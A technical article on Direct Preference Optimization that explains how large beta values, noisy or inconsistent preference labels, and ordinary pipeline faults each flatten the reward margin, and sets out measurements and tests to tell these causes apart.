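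The policy can still move in the dead zone. With τ at 0.0006, the zone covers betas up to 0.0012, but the run at a beta of 0.001 moved the policy by 28 nats and reached about a third of the peak KL. Kruzhilov allows for some movement there and attributes it to random updates.

The speed formula suggests a simpler explanation, that training in Kruzhilov's runs was slow from start to finish. The runs show no sign that it stopped. In the logs, the gradient of the batch-average Δ starts with a norm of about 250, and the learning rates add up to 0.91 over the whole run, so kt is about 57,000. For betas of 0.0005 and 0.001, the formula gives gaps of 14 and 28 nats, and the measured gaps are 16.2 and 28.1.

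The same calculation is much less accurate at larger betas. At 0.0025 it gives 68 nats instead of 152, partly because the gradient norm grew during training while the formula holds it fixed. At 0.04 it gives 112 instead of 29. The formula also assumes that every pair is identical and cleanly labelled. This assumption matters most once margins are large enough that difficult or disputed pairs hold down the average.

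Kruzhilov also estimates that beta must be above roughly 0.03 for a run of this length to reach its stopping point, where the gradients fade before the steps run out. With a smaller beta, the run ends mainly because it runs out of steps. The estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, since using the larger gradient norm from later in the run would halve it. Hugging Face's default of 0.1 is above both figures, though a different dataset or learning rate would change the threshold.

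### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on βΔ, so a gap Δ of 100 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss as a gap of 50 nats at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov shows that whole training runs can also match in this way.

The main comparison uses UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. One run had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The other had double the beta and half the learning rate. After six epochs, averaged over four seeds, the results were:

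| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.814 | 0.278 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval accuracy, strict, by prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The two policies have nearly identical losses, but one has moved about three times as far from the reference model as the other. That policy scores about 14 percentage points lower than the other on AlpacaEval 2, where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. It also scores lower on IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge model to check whether answers follow instructions, though the difference is smaller.

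The learning rate changed along with beta, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of beta. It does show that you can't tell from a loss curve how far the policy has moved.

The speed formula does not predict the near-equal losses. The second run has twice the value of kβ², so on a clean pair its margin would stay about ln 2, or 0.69, ahead. Kruzhilov suggests that both runs stop when random variation outweighs the remaining push, which happens at the same margin in each. The ceiling set by label agreement could also bring both runs to about the same margin, since it does not depend on beta either. These two explanations are hard to separate without a version of the experiment on altered labels.

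Further pairs of runs on other data gave mixed results:

- On HelpSteer3, betas of 0.05 and 0.1 ended with losses of 0.583 and 0.585, but the KL divergence differed by a factor of ten. This comparison had one seed.
- On another UltraFeedback run with a 3-billion-parameter model called Ministral, betas of 0.01 and 0.03 ended within 0.004 of each other in loss and differed about sixfold in KL.
- On HH-RLHF, an older and noisier dataset from Anthropic, the training losses stayed apart. Validation losses differed by up to 0.03 during the run.

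### Do other sweeps agree?

Kruzhilov also trained on UltraFeedback with AdamW, at betas of 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³. Only the run at 10⁻³ clearly learned. In the others, the KL divergence stayed close to zero. Their loss also stayed near 0.693, but this is weak evidence that they didn't learn, because at a beta of 10⁻⁶ even a gap of 1,000 nats would leave the loss almost unchanged.

The small constant in Adam's denominator does not fully explain this. By Kruzhilov's own estimate, a run with a beta of 10⁻⁶ should start at about 60% of the normal step size and rise from there. In any case, these betas are far below the values people normally use, so the runs can't show what a large beta does.

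Kruzhilov's runs on HelpSteer3 give a more useful AdamW comparison. Kruzhilov divided the loss by beta, but Adam largely cancels a constant multiplier, so these runs should behave much like ordinary DPO. The run at a beta of 0.002 separated the held-out responses more than the run at 0.015. The run at 0.015 still had the lower ordinary DPO loss because its smaller gap was multiplied by a larger beta, as expected from the Adam formula. However, the range is narrow, and both values are well below 0.1.

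In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B with LoRA at thirteen betas from 0.0005 to 0.1, for 200 steps of four pairs each. The final preference margin was 1.4 at the smallest beta, rose to 7.3 at 0.008, fell to 4.5 at 0.012, and rose again to 8.3 at 0.1.

The displacement implied by these margins depends on whether they include beta. If they do, Δ fell from 2,800 nats at the smallest beta to 83 at the largest. That fits the usual view, although 2,800 nats would be an enormous shift after so little training. If they do not, the figures are log-ratio gaps, and the policy moved farthest on those pairs at a beta of 0.1, where it moved little in Kruzhilov's sweep. Multiplying by beta then gives reward margins from 0.0007 up to 0.83. On either reading, the largest beta has the largest reward margin. The dip in the middle is weaker evidence, because each figure comes from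 one main run.

Pollanen also found that a higher margin can go with a worse model. Across the same thirteen betas, Llama-2-7B's margin had a correlation of −0.91 with its score on logic questions. The logic score rests on only three questions, and beta may be affecting both numbers, since it changes from run to run and can enter the margin directly. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose beta by looking for the largest margin.

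Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dataset at betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and plotted its win rate against KL divergence. They also examined how a small change in beta would affect individual pairs. They estimated each new policy without retraining, by moving the current model's outputs towards or away from the reference model's.

By that estimate, a lower beta widens the gap between the two responses for some pairs and narrows it for others, and the pairs where it narrows have smaller reward margins. The estimate itself produces much of this pattern, because moving away from the reference roughly multiplies every Δ by the same number, making positive gaps more positive and negative gaps more negative. The estimate is reasonable for policies that have finished training, but it cannot show which beta reaches that point faster.

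### Which flat margins fit a large beta

A large beta can keep Δ small. The reward margin, which is Δ multiplied by beta, may still look healthy while the policy's outputs hardly change, as in Kruzhilov's run with a beta of 0.3. To someone who measures log-probabilities directly, without multiplying by beta, the small Δ looks like a failure to learn.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) may have run into this problem in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 reasoning problems and their reversed versions. Each DPO pair contrasted the answer to a problem with the answer to its reversed version. After training, the gap in average log-probability per token between chosen and rejected responses was only slightly larger. Deng and colleagues suggest that the two directions of reasoning gave the model conflicting signals.

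But they used a beta of 0.6 on very long responses. Widening the gap by just 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens would make Δ 10 nats and the margin 6, leaving a gradient weight of about 0.0025. Training would then nearly stop, with hardly any visible separation. Either cause could produce their result, and testing only one beta can't show which did.

A large beta can also make the margin itself flatten at a high level. The margin on a clean pair slows to logarithmic growth sooner, so its curve climbs steeply and then seems to stop rising.

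A large beta does not easily explain a plateau at a margin of about 1. At that margin, a clean pair still has a gradient weight of 0.27, and a larger beta makes the margin rise faster, at a rate proportional to β² under plain gradient descent and roughly to β under Adam. Something else must be holding the average in place, such as conflicting labels, pairs the model cannot learn, or a learning rate that has decayed too far.

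A large beta is least convincing as an explanation when the margin is stuck near zero. With a beta of 0.5, a margin of 0.05 means that Δ is only 0.1 nats, so the policy has barely moved and the gradient weights are still close to one half. Lowering beta to free the policy would make the early margin smaller. At the same learning rate, going from 0.5 to 0.1 would divide it by about 25 under plain gradient descent and by about 5 under Adam. If someone raises beta but also cuts the learning rate heavily, the margin can climb more slowly because of the lower learning rate. A very small beta is a more likely cause of a margin near zero. With a beta of 0.0005, Kruzhilov's policy had reached a Δ of 16 nats, but the margin was still only 0.008.

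## How do wrong and inconsistent labels flatten the margin in practice?

Conflicting labels on similar pairs hold the reward margin down. Random mistakes, near ties and lasting disagreements between annotators all produce such conflicts. A bias that every annotator shares does not, because the labels are then consistent. If every annotator favours long answers, the margin grows normally while the policy learns to write long answers.

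### Four kinds of noise

Random flips can affect any pair, even the most obvious. If everyone agrees on the better response, flipping one label in five at random gives every pair an optimal margin of ln 4, or 1.39. Collecting more labels per pair helps with this kind of noise, because a majority vote of three is wrong only about 10% of the time, which raises the optimal margin to 2.15.

Near ties arise when two responses are about equally good and chance decides the label. Im and Li model this by setting the probability of a correct label to σ(d/ω), where d is the true difference in reward and ω controls how random the labels are. The optimal margin is then d/ω, which is large for pairs with a large difference and almost zero for close pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats ties as a separate category from correct and reversed labels. When both responses are similarly good or similarly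 bad, there is no correct preference for the label to reverse.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that annotators who agree on the better response may still score it inconsistently. If a dataset's labels come from comparing separately assigned scores, that inconsistency can reverse the label on a close pair without changing the label on a clear one.

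Two datasets can therefore look equally noisy, with a perfect model matching 80% of the labels in each, and still give very different margins. In the first, random flips reduce agreement to 80% everywhere, and the logged average margin settles at 0.83. In the second, the labels on 40% of the pairs are random, and everyone agrees on the other 60%. The margin on the agreed pairs has no upper limit. Once it reaches 3, the logged average is 1.8, provided the model can distinguish those pairs from the random ones.

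Annotators can disagree persistently without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the more detailed one. If nothing in the prompt indicates who labelled a pair, agreement is 60% and the optimal margin is 0.41, the same as if 40% of the labels had been reversed at random. If the two groups labelled recognisably different prompts, the model can learn a separate preference for each, which removes the conflict. A majority vote also raises the margin, but only by discarding the smaller group's view, because with enough votes per pair the shorter answer wins almost every time.

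With one label per pair, an honest minority opinion is hard to tell from a reversed label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives the lowest possible error rate for judging from one label whether it was reversed, when the pair's true margin m is known. If reversed and intact labels are equally likely beforehand, that rate is 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 25% at a margin of 1.10 and 40% at 0.41.

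A bias that all annotators share does not make their labels conflict. Cho and colleagues mention that superficial cues, including length and confident wording, influence preference labels. If annotators choose the longer response 90% of the time, regardless of quality, a policy that has learned only to write longer responses can reach a margin of 2.20 and 90% pair accuracy. Held-out labels from the same annotators contain the same bias, so the validation curves look just as good. If only some annotators have the bias, their labels conflict with those of the others, which lowers the margin.

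Some datasets try to limit such biases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked annotators to focus on substance and used a language model to classify their written justifications. Stylistic factors appeared in 5.9% of the justifications and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. But an annotator swayed by a confident tone may not notice or report it. The stylistic figure also excludes remarks about length, which fall in a different category because verbosity is one of the dataset's rating criteria.

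### How much noise do preference datasets contain?

Djuhera and colleagues scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and counted how often the chosen response scored higher. It did so in 70–80% of pairs in four open datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer). A fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer mismatches, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature makes the worse response easy to identify. A brief comparison with another reward model gave similar results.

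This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. Suppose a label is wrong with probability ε and the reward model with probability f, independently. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

ε(1 − f) + f(1 − ε).

A disagreement rate of 25% could mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong and the reward model is perfect, that every label is right and the reward model errs on a quarter of them, or that 14% of the labels are wrong and the reward model errs 15% of the time. Many disagreements may also be over near ties. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between almost identical responses, and they found that the reward differences in HelpSteer cluster around zero. Shared biases, by contrast, make the disagreement rate too low. If annotators and the reward model both favour long answers, they will agree on some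 wrong labels.

Older estimates have the same problem. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites noise rates from earlier work of 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 21–37% for reward models on four tasks. In the reward-model figures, a mismatch between the model and the dataset's label counts as the model's error, whereas Djuhera and colleagues treat it as a possible error in the dataset. The mismatch alone doesn't show which is right. Im and Li put the noise in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset at about 25–30%, citing a 2024 analysis by Wang and colleagues.

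Measuring agreement between annotators doesn't require a reward model. Dataset papers often report this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The quadratic-weighted version penalises a two-step disagreement on the rating scale four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 samples, and above 0.8 in each of its four subsets (general, code, multilingual and STEM). This is high, but it doesn't mean annotators pick the same winner 89% of the time. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.95. If individual annotators' scores vary about as much, the squared difference between two unrelated scores would average 2 × 1.95², or 7.6. With a kappa of 0.89, the average for two scores of the same pair is 11% of that, or about 0.84, so two annotators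 typically differ by about 0.9 of a step. A difference of that size will rarely change the winner of a clear pair, but it easily can when both scores are close to zero.

Kappa can also rise because of how a dataset selects its annotations. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included collecting up to five annotations per sample and keeping the three that agreed most. If five annotators chose between two equally good responses, at least three votes would match, so the three retained votes would always be unanimous, even if every annotator tossed a coin. HelpSteer2 used graded scores, which weakens the effect, but the selection still favours agreement. Unanimous votes on different ties could also favour opposite responses, so training on them would not teach a model a consistent preference.

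The model's ceiling can also be lower than the annotators' agreement suggests. Kruzhilov's two runs on HelpSteer3, at betas of 0.05 and 0.1, ended with losses of about 0.58, which is what a fully trained policy would have if every pair had 73% agreement. Some of the shortfall could come from the training setup, and some from labels that depend on things the model can't predict, such as which of two programs runs. Two annotators who test the programs will agree, but the model may predict the winner no better than chance.

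### Adding flips on purpose

Gao and colleagues created the label errors themselves, so they knew which labels were wrong. They trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, with ordinary DPO at a beta of 0.5. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and helpful dialogue from Anthropic's data. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and grouped them into four pairs. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to determine the correct label for each pair and, after training, to compare the policy's outputs with those of the starting model.

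They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise reversed a fixed share of the labels.
- Stochastic noise made reversals more likely on close pairs, using the same formula as Im and Li's uncertain labels.
- Gaussian noise added an error to each response's score before comparing them, to imitate an imperfect reward model.

Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%, where the labels contain no information. All three kinds of noise were about equally harmful at the same rate.

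Gao and colleagues report win rates instead of margins, but the margins their labels would allow can be calculated. The table gives the optimal margin and logged average for random flips. Its last two columns give the optimal margin under stochastic noise, at the TL;DR noise settings, for pairs whose rewards differ by 2 and by 0.5.

| Noise rate | Random: optimal margin | Random: logged average | Stochastic: difference of 2 | Stochastic: difference of 0.5 |
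|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 2.65 | 10.0 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.76 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

As random label noise increases, the margin should fall long before the win rate does. Between 10% and 30% noise, the average logged margin loses about four fifths of its value, while the measured win rate falls by less than 20 points. Between 40% and 50% noise, the win rate collapses, but the average logged margin falls by only 0.08. A policy can therefore improve considerably even if its margin stays nearly flat.

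A small margin can be useful because the policy still shifts towards the better response. At 40% random noise and a beta of 0.5, the optimal margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the better response against the worse one by 2.25.

Runs with equally useful policies can also have different margins. At 20% noise, random flips give every pair an optimal margin of 1.39, while stochastic noise gives a clear pair 2.2 and a close one 0.56. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the errors are distributed differently across pairs. When they removed pairs with a small reward difference, the noise rate dropped for stochastic and Gaussian noise but stayed the same for random flips, which affect clear and close pairs alike.

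Im and Li measured held-out accuracy instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on Anthropic's persona evaluations, which test a model for particular traits. They reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points and ran each setting ten times. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate when the model already represented positive and negative examples very differently. The average representations were 18.3 units apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" but only 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions", where accuracy began its steady decline at a much lower flip rate.

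Their theory also explains why the amount of data matters. Random errors tend to cancel when many similar examples point the same way, but the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% therefore requires about 16 times as many examples. A persona dataset concerns a single trait, so nearly all its examples reinforce one another. In a general chat dataset, some kinds of prompt may have only a few examples, and a few flipped labels could determine what the policy learns about them.

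Plain DPO also got worse as flipped labels increased in other experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues saw its performance drop under heavy noise on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports that quality declines steadily as the share of flipped labels grows. These results concern quality or accuracy, so they support the idea that flips weaken the training signal but don't directly test the predicted fall in the margin.

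### Margins on clear and unclear prompts

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) plotted training margins in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. They divided prompts by how much the possible responses differ in quality. Most answers to "Are you an AI assistant?" are nearly interchangeable, whereas answers to "How to hack a computer?" range from a refusal to harmful instructions.

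For each prompt, they generated five responses and used a reward model to estimate the probability that one response in each pair would be preferred over the other. The variance of these probabilities is the prompt's preference variance. It is zero if every probability is 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every probability is 0 or 1.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations. The margin rose fastest and ended highest on the high-variance half, and rose slowest and ended lowest on the low-variance half. The final loss was lowest on the high-variance half and highest on the low-variance half.

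All three runs used a beta of 0.1, the same learning rate and two epochs, so beta cannot explain the difference. Human labeling mistakes can't either, because the labels came from a reward model's scores. In the benchmark comparisons, the highest-scoring generated response was labeled chosen and the lowest-scoring was labeled rejected. The obvious remaining explanation is closeness between the two responses, which could slow the margin's growth in two ways. A tiny difference in score may decide the label, which makes the winner hard for the policy to predict. The responses may also share so much wording that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other, so Δ barely changes even if the label is correct.

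Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem, but the training curves are better evidence. The theorem limits a prompt's DPO gradient to at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. This limit is loose, because reducing the variance a thousandfold lowers it only tenfold. A more serious problem arises at the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero. The variance under the policy's own rewards is then zero too, so the theorem implies a zero gradient, although a real labelled pair starts with a gradient weight of one half. The proof assumes that both responses are drawn at random from the policy and never uses the label that says which one won.

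The differences in quality were modest. On AlpacaEval 2, the Chatbot Arena models had length-adjusted win rates of 36.2% after training on the high-variance half, 33.6% on the random half and 32.9% on the low-variance half. Standard errors were typically one to two percentage points, so the last two models are practically indistinguishable in win rate, even though their margin curves differed.

### Memorising wrong labels

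A second epoch can raise a margin that conflicting labels had flattened, because the model is now training on pairs it has already trained on once. In the earlier example with 75% agreement, the logged margin averages 0.55, from margins of 1.10 for majority labels and −1.10 for minority labels.

Suppose the model also memorizes something specific to each pair, and that training on a pair once raises its margin by its gradient weight. A pair with a majority label has a weight of 0.25, so its margin rises to 1.35. A pair with a minority label has a weight of 0.75, so its margin rises to −0.35. The logged average then jumps from 0.55 to about 0.92 when the second epoch begins, while the average on new pairs stays at 0.55.

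Half of this jump comes from the quarter of pairs with minority labels. The whole jump equals the mean gradient weight, so noisier data should produce a larger one. The same calculation gives 0.18 at 90% agreement and 0.48 at 60%. The real size depends on the learning rate, the model and how much it forgets during the epoch, but the direction should be the same.

In experiments on ordinary classification, networks learned the general pattern before they memorised the wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons on data with 20% or 40% of the labels corrupted. At epoch 5, the networks still predicted the original, correct label for about 96% of the corrupted examples and had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was halfway complete by epochs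 18 to 23. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then declined as memorisation increased.

These epoch numbers don't apply to DPO. A language model with billions of parameters may memorise a small preference dataset much sooner, while DPO's low learning rates could delay memorisation. Training for only one to three epochs may or may not be short enough to avoid much of it.

There is little evidence from DPO itself for a jump in training margins between epochs. Im and Li trained for two epochs and still found good held-out accuracy at moderate flip rates on the well-separated trait, so two passes did not teach the model enough wrong labels to ruin its accuracy on that trait. Guo and colleagues also used two epochs, but they describe only how quickly the training margins grew and don't mention a jump. None of the flip experiments compares training margins with held-out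 margins from one epoch to the next. The jump is therefore a well-motivated prediction for DPO, and its best experimental support comes from much smaller networks.

A clear jump in the training margin with no change on held-out pairs shows that the model is memorising individual examples. It does not prove that the labels are wrong, because correct labels that the model could not predict on the first pass also have large gradient weights and are just as easy to memorise.

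## Which measurements and tests tell the causes apart?

Several ordinary faults flatten the reward margin much as a large beta or noisy labels would. Most take minutes to rule out, so they are worth checking before starting another training run.

### Faults that imitate both explanations

A learning rate that is too low leaves the margin near zero and the loss near 0.693, and a DPO guide by walkinglabs lists it as a likely cause of a loss that stays there. The right rate depends heavily on the optimiser. Hugging Face's trainer defaults to 10⁻⁶, and Kruzhilov used similar rates with AdamW but 2 × 10⁻⁴ with plain SGD, so a rate copied from one optimiser to the other can be wrong by a factor of hundreds. One check is to raise the rate tenfold for a few hundred steps. Early in a run the margin grows in proportion to the learning rate, so it should rise about ten times as far, whereas a margin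 already at a label ceiling will not move.

A decayed learning rate is harder to spot. Under a linear schedule, the last third of the steps accounts for a ninth of the accumulated learning rate, and the last tenth for a hundredth. Plotting the margin against accumulated learning rate instead of step number removes this effect. If the curve is still climbing on that axis, the schedule caused the plateau. Kruzhilov warns that you can't identify the cause of a plateau that appears only after the rate has become negligible, since any run stops changing at that point. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint at a constant rate is the way to find the cause.

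A tiny beta can also keep the logged margin near zero. Dividing the margin by beta will reveal this. To compare runs, Kruzhilov computes a held-out loss from the policy's own log-probability gap, with 1 in place of beta. This loss was 9.9 at a beta of 0.0025 and 13.9 at 0.0005, although both runs had average reward margins below 0.4.

The reference model can also change during training. Hugging Face's trainer has an option, off by default, that periodically mixes the current policy into the reference. Each update pulls the log-ratios back towards zero, so the margin can stay flat while the policy keeps changing. Measuring Δ against the original checkpoint avoids this problem.

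Chosen and rejected responses that are nearly the same also slow the margin. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one step of gradient descent on a pair changes Δ by about

ηβσ(−m) · (‖g_c‖² − 2 g_c·g_r + ‖g_r‖²),

where g_c and g_r are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The bracket equals ‖g_c − g_r‖², so the gap grows very slowly if the two gradients nearly coincide. With equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.95, it grows at a twentieth of the speed it would have if the gradients were perpendicular.

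Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label tweets as positive or negative, and varied how many words the right and wrong answers shared. When each answer was a single token, the two answers' gradients had a negative cosine similarity and the right answer became more probable. When both answers continued with the same words after the sentiment word, the similarity was positive and grew with the length of the shared ending, and the right answer became less probable. They tracked probabilities and gradients, not the reward margin, so its slower growth is inferred from the formula.

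The norm of g_c − g_r is a better check than the cosine because a shared opening adds the same vector to both gradients, which raises the cosine but leaves the difference unchanged. Whether the chosen and rejected rewards rise and fall together takes less compute to check, but it is weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues saw that pattern in the log-probabilities when training on Reddit summaries, in runs where the margin still grew.

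Truncation can look like either a dead run or bad labels. By default, Hugging Face's trainer limits each prompt and response to a combined 1,024 tokens and keeps the start, so a 900-token prompt leaves only 124 tokens of each response. If the two responses begin with the same 124 tokens, they become identical and Δ stays at zero. Such a pair also lowers pair accuracy, because the chosen response never has the higher reward. If truncation removes the final answer that decided the label, the model can no longer predict the label, and the pair behaves as if it were randomly labeled.

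A faulty chat template can do similar damage by dropping part of a response or misplacing the boundary between prompt and response. A reliable way to catch both problems is to convert a few dozen tokenised pairs back into text and read them. Counting the pairs whose Δ is still exactly zero after some updates also helps.

Reading the pairs can reveal that the pipeline swapped chosen and rejected throughout the dataset, which no margin curve can show. The swapped labels still agree with one another, so the margin grows normally while the policy learns to prefer the worse responses. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes the same symmetry in its own objective, which does not change if one reverses every label and inverts every estimate of a label's reliability.

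Finally, the model may have too few trainable parameters. Kruzhilov's LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B had 33 million, enough to move the policy by 1 nat per token at the peak of the sweep. A much smaller adapter, or one frozen by mistake, may not move it that far. The trainer's count of trainable parameters will show whether the adapter is frozen, and the hundred-pair test below will show whether a small one can fit anything.

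Evaluation curves alone were not enough to explain one forum user's stall. The user had enlarged a DPO dataset with broader and better data, but the evaluation loss and reward metrics still flattened after exactly 100 steps every time. Changing beta and the learning rate made no difference. If saturation were the cause, those changes should have shifted the step at which the curves flattened. A label ceiling could keep the final level fixed, but the time taken to reach it should also have shifted. Something tied to the step number would fit better, such as the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data, or an evaluation every 100 steps that hid when the curves flattened. The user reported neither the training margin nor the learning rate at step 100, and nobody established the cause.

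### What each cause looks like

A fixed set of pairs makes the curves much easier to read, because the average no longer changes with the contents of each batch. A few hundred training pairs and a few hundred held-out pairs are enough. An evaluation script can score them with the policy and the reference at every checkpoint and save each pair's margin.

The table shows the pattern expected when each cause acts alone. Its values come from the formulas for the margin, and real runs will often show a mix of these patterns.

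| Cause | m | m/β | Loss | Training and held-out accuracy | Mean gradient weight | KL per token | Histogram of pair margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early saturation at large beta | Above about 3, rising very slowly | Small: 8 nats for m = 4 at beta 0.5 | Below 0.05 | Training near 100%; held-out also high if the model generalises | Below 0.05 | Low | One hump well above zero |
| Noisy labels | Moderate: 0.55 at 75% agreement | Larger at smaller beta: 5.5 nats at 0.1 | 0.56 at 75% agreement | Both near the label agreement; training accuracy rises later if the model memorises | 0.375 at 75% agreement | Depends on beta | Humps on both sides of zero, or a broad spread across it |
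| Training never started | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.693 | Both near 50% | 0.5 | Zero, within sampling error | Narrow spike at zero |

Computing the gradient weight for each pair before averaging gives the true mean weight. If half the pairs have a margin of 8 and the other half a margin of 0, the average margin is 4, which would give a weight of 0.018. The true mean weight is 0.25, because half the pairs have not moved.

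The trainer's logged gradient norm is a poor substitute for the per-pair weights. Kruzhilov splits the norm for a single pair into three factors: beta, the gradient weight, and the norm of the gradient of Δ. In a run with a beta of 0.075, the estimated norm of the gradient of Δ rose from 242 to about 370 during the first epoch, but the total gradient still fell, mainly because the weights shrank. The logged norm also falls at a noise ceiling, where the weights stay large but the gradients cancel, so only the per-pair weights distinguish the two cases.

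KL per token is estimated from samples, so it is imprecise. In one of Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, at a beta of 0.1, the estimate after the first epoch was −0.003, although a true KL divergence can't be negative. The validation loss had already fallen to 0.590. A KL estimate near zero therefore doesn't prove that training never started, and learning can show up much sooner in the loss.

The KL divergence also varies with beta, whatever the labels are like, so a KL of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing beta. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a sweep of beta in online DPO, which generates new pairs as it trains. At the point where each policy scored best, the KL was 0.061 with a beta of 0.1 and 0.887 with a beta of 0.002. These values are smoothed, so they only roughly support the usual link between a large beta and a small displacement.

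The histogram is the most informative column but also the easiest to misread. *Less is More* (2025) plotted margins for three datasets (TL;DR, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) and found that many were close to zero, which it attributes to ambiguous labels. In its training runs, loss also fell and the margin rose more slowly for pairs with small margins. The implicit margins came from a 3-billion-parameter model after DPO on only 2,000 pairs, so some of the clustering near zero may just reflect how little the model had trained. But short DPO training can't explain why margins from a separate reward model also clustered around zero.

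Near ties don't always have margins near zero. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) separated clear pairs from tied ones in Chinese–English translation. When the training data included both kinds, held-out tied pairs had average margins below 0.4 and clear pairs had averages above 2.3. Models trained only on clear pairs gave most ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1, and so a large positive or negative margin. Humps on both sides of zero can therefore come from overconfidence about ties as well as from reversed labels.

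### Three invented runs

The numbers below are made up to show how to read the table. All come from training pairs.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Logged margin m | 4.0 | 0.55 | Near 0 |
| Log-ratio gap m/β | 8 | 5.5 | Near 0 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Pair accuracy | Near 100% | 75% | Near 50% |
| Mean gradient weight | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Run A is saturated. A clean pair with a margin of 4 has a loss of 0.018 and a gradient weight of 0.018, so nearly every pair must be close to the average. If even 5% of them had a margin of −4, they would add 0.2 to the loss. The margin can still grow, but it looks flat on a chart because, at a constant learning rate, going from 4 to 5 would take about 1.6 times as many steps as the whole run so far.

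These training figures don't prove that Run A had clean labels, because a model that memorised wrong labels would have the same ones. Held-out accuracy would distinguish the two cases. At 90%, the saturation is probably harmless, while 60% would mean that the model has learned little beyond its training pairs.

In Run B, the accuracy, margin, loss and mean gradient weight all match the ceiling calculated earlier for a label agreement of 75%.

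Accuracy alone would not have shown that the run had reached the ceiling. A similar run could have the same 75% accuracy but a margin of only 0.20, a loss of 0.61 and a mean weight of 0.45. That run would still be below the ceiling, and more training should raise its margin.

The match in Run B shows that the policy's confidence fits the labels it can predict, but not why a quarter of the labels contradict its predictions. Annotators may have made mistakes or disagreed, or the deciding information may be missing from the text. Label noise does keep the loss above zero, as walkinglabs says, but so does stopping early, since a clean pair at a margin of 1 still has a loss of 0.31.

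Run C could have random labels or could have failed to start. Both give an average margin near zero and an accuracy near 50%. The spread of the individual margins helps, because random labels push the policy one way and then the other, while in a run that never started nothing moves. For small margins centred on zero with standard deviation s, the average loss is about

ln 2 + s²/8,

because the second derivative of −log σ at zero is one quarter. A standard deviation of 0.4 raises the loss to 0.713, so the third decimal place is worth logging. Very small movements will still be hard to see this way. If Run C's accuracy were near 0 instead of 50%, identical truncated responses would be the first thing to suspect.

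### Halving beta and retraining

Halving beta separates some causes because m and Δ should change differently under each. The test needs two runs with the same data, learning rate, schedule, number of steps and random seed, compared on the same fixed pairs.

At a noise ceiling, halving beta leaves the margin unchanged because m* = ln(p/(1 − p)) does not contain beta. The log-ratio gap doubles because Δ* = m*/β. Run B's logged average margin would stay at 0.55 while its average Δ rose from 5.5 to 11.

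If a saturated SGD run stops when the gradient factor βσ(−m) falls to a fixed tolerance τ, the final margin is m = ln(β/τ − 1), or about ln(β/τ) when the margin is large. Halving β then lowers the final margin by about ln 2, or 0.69.

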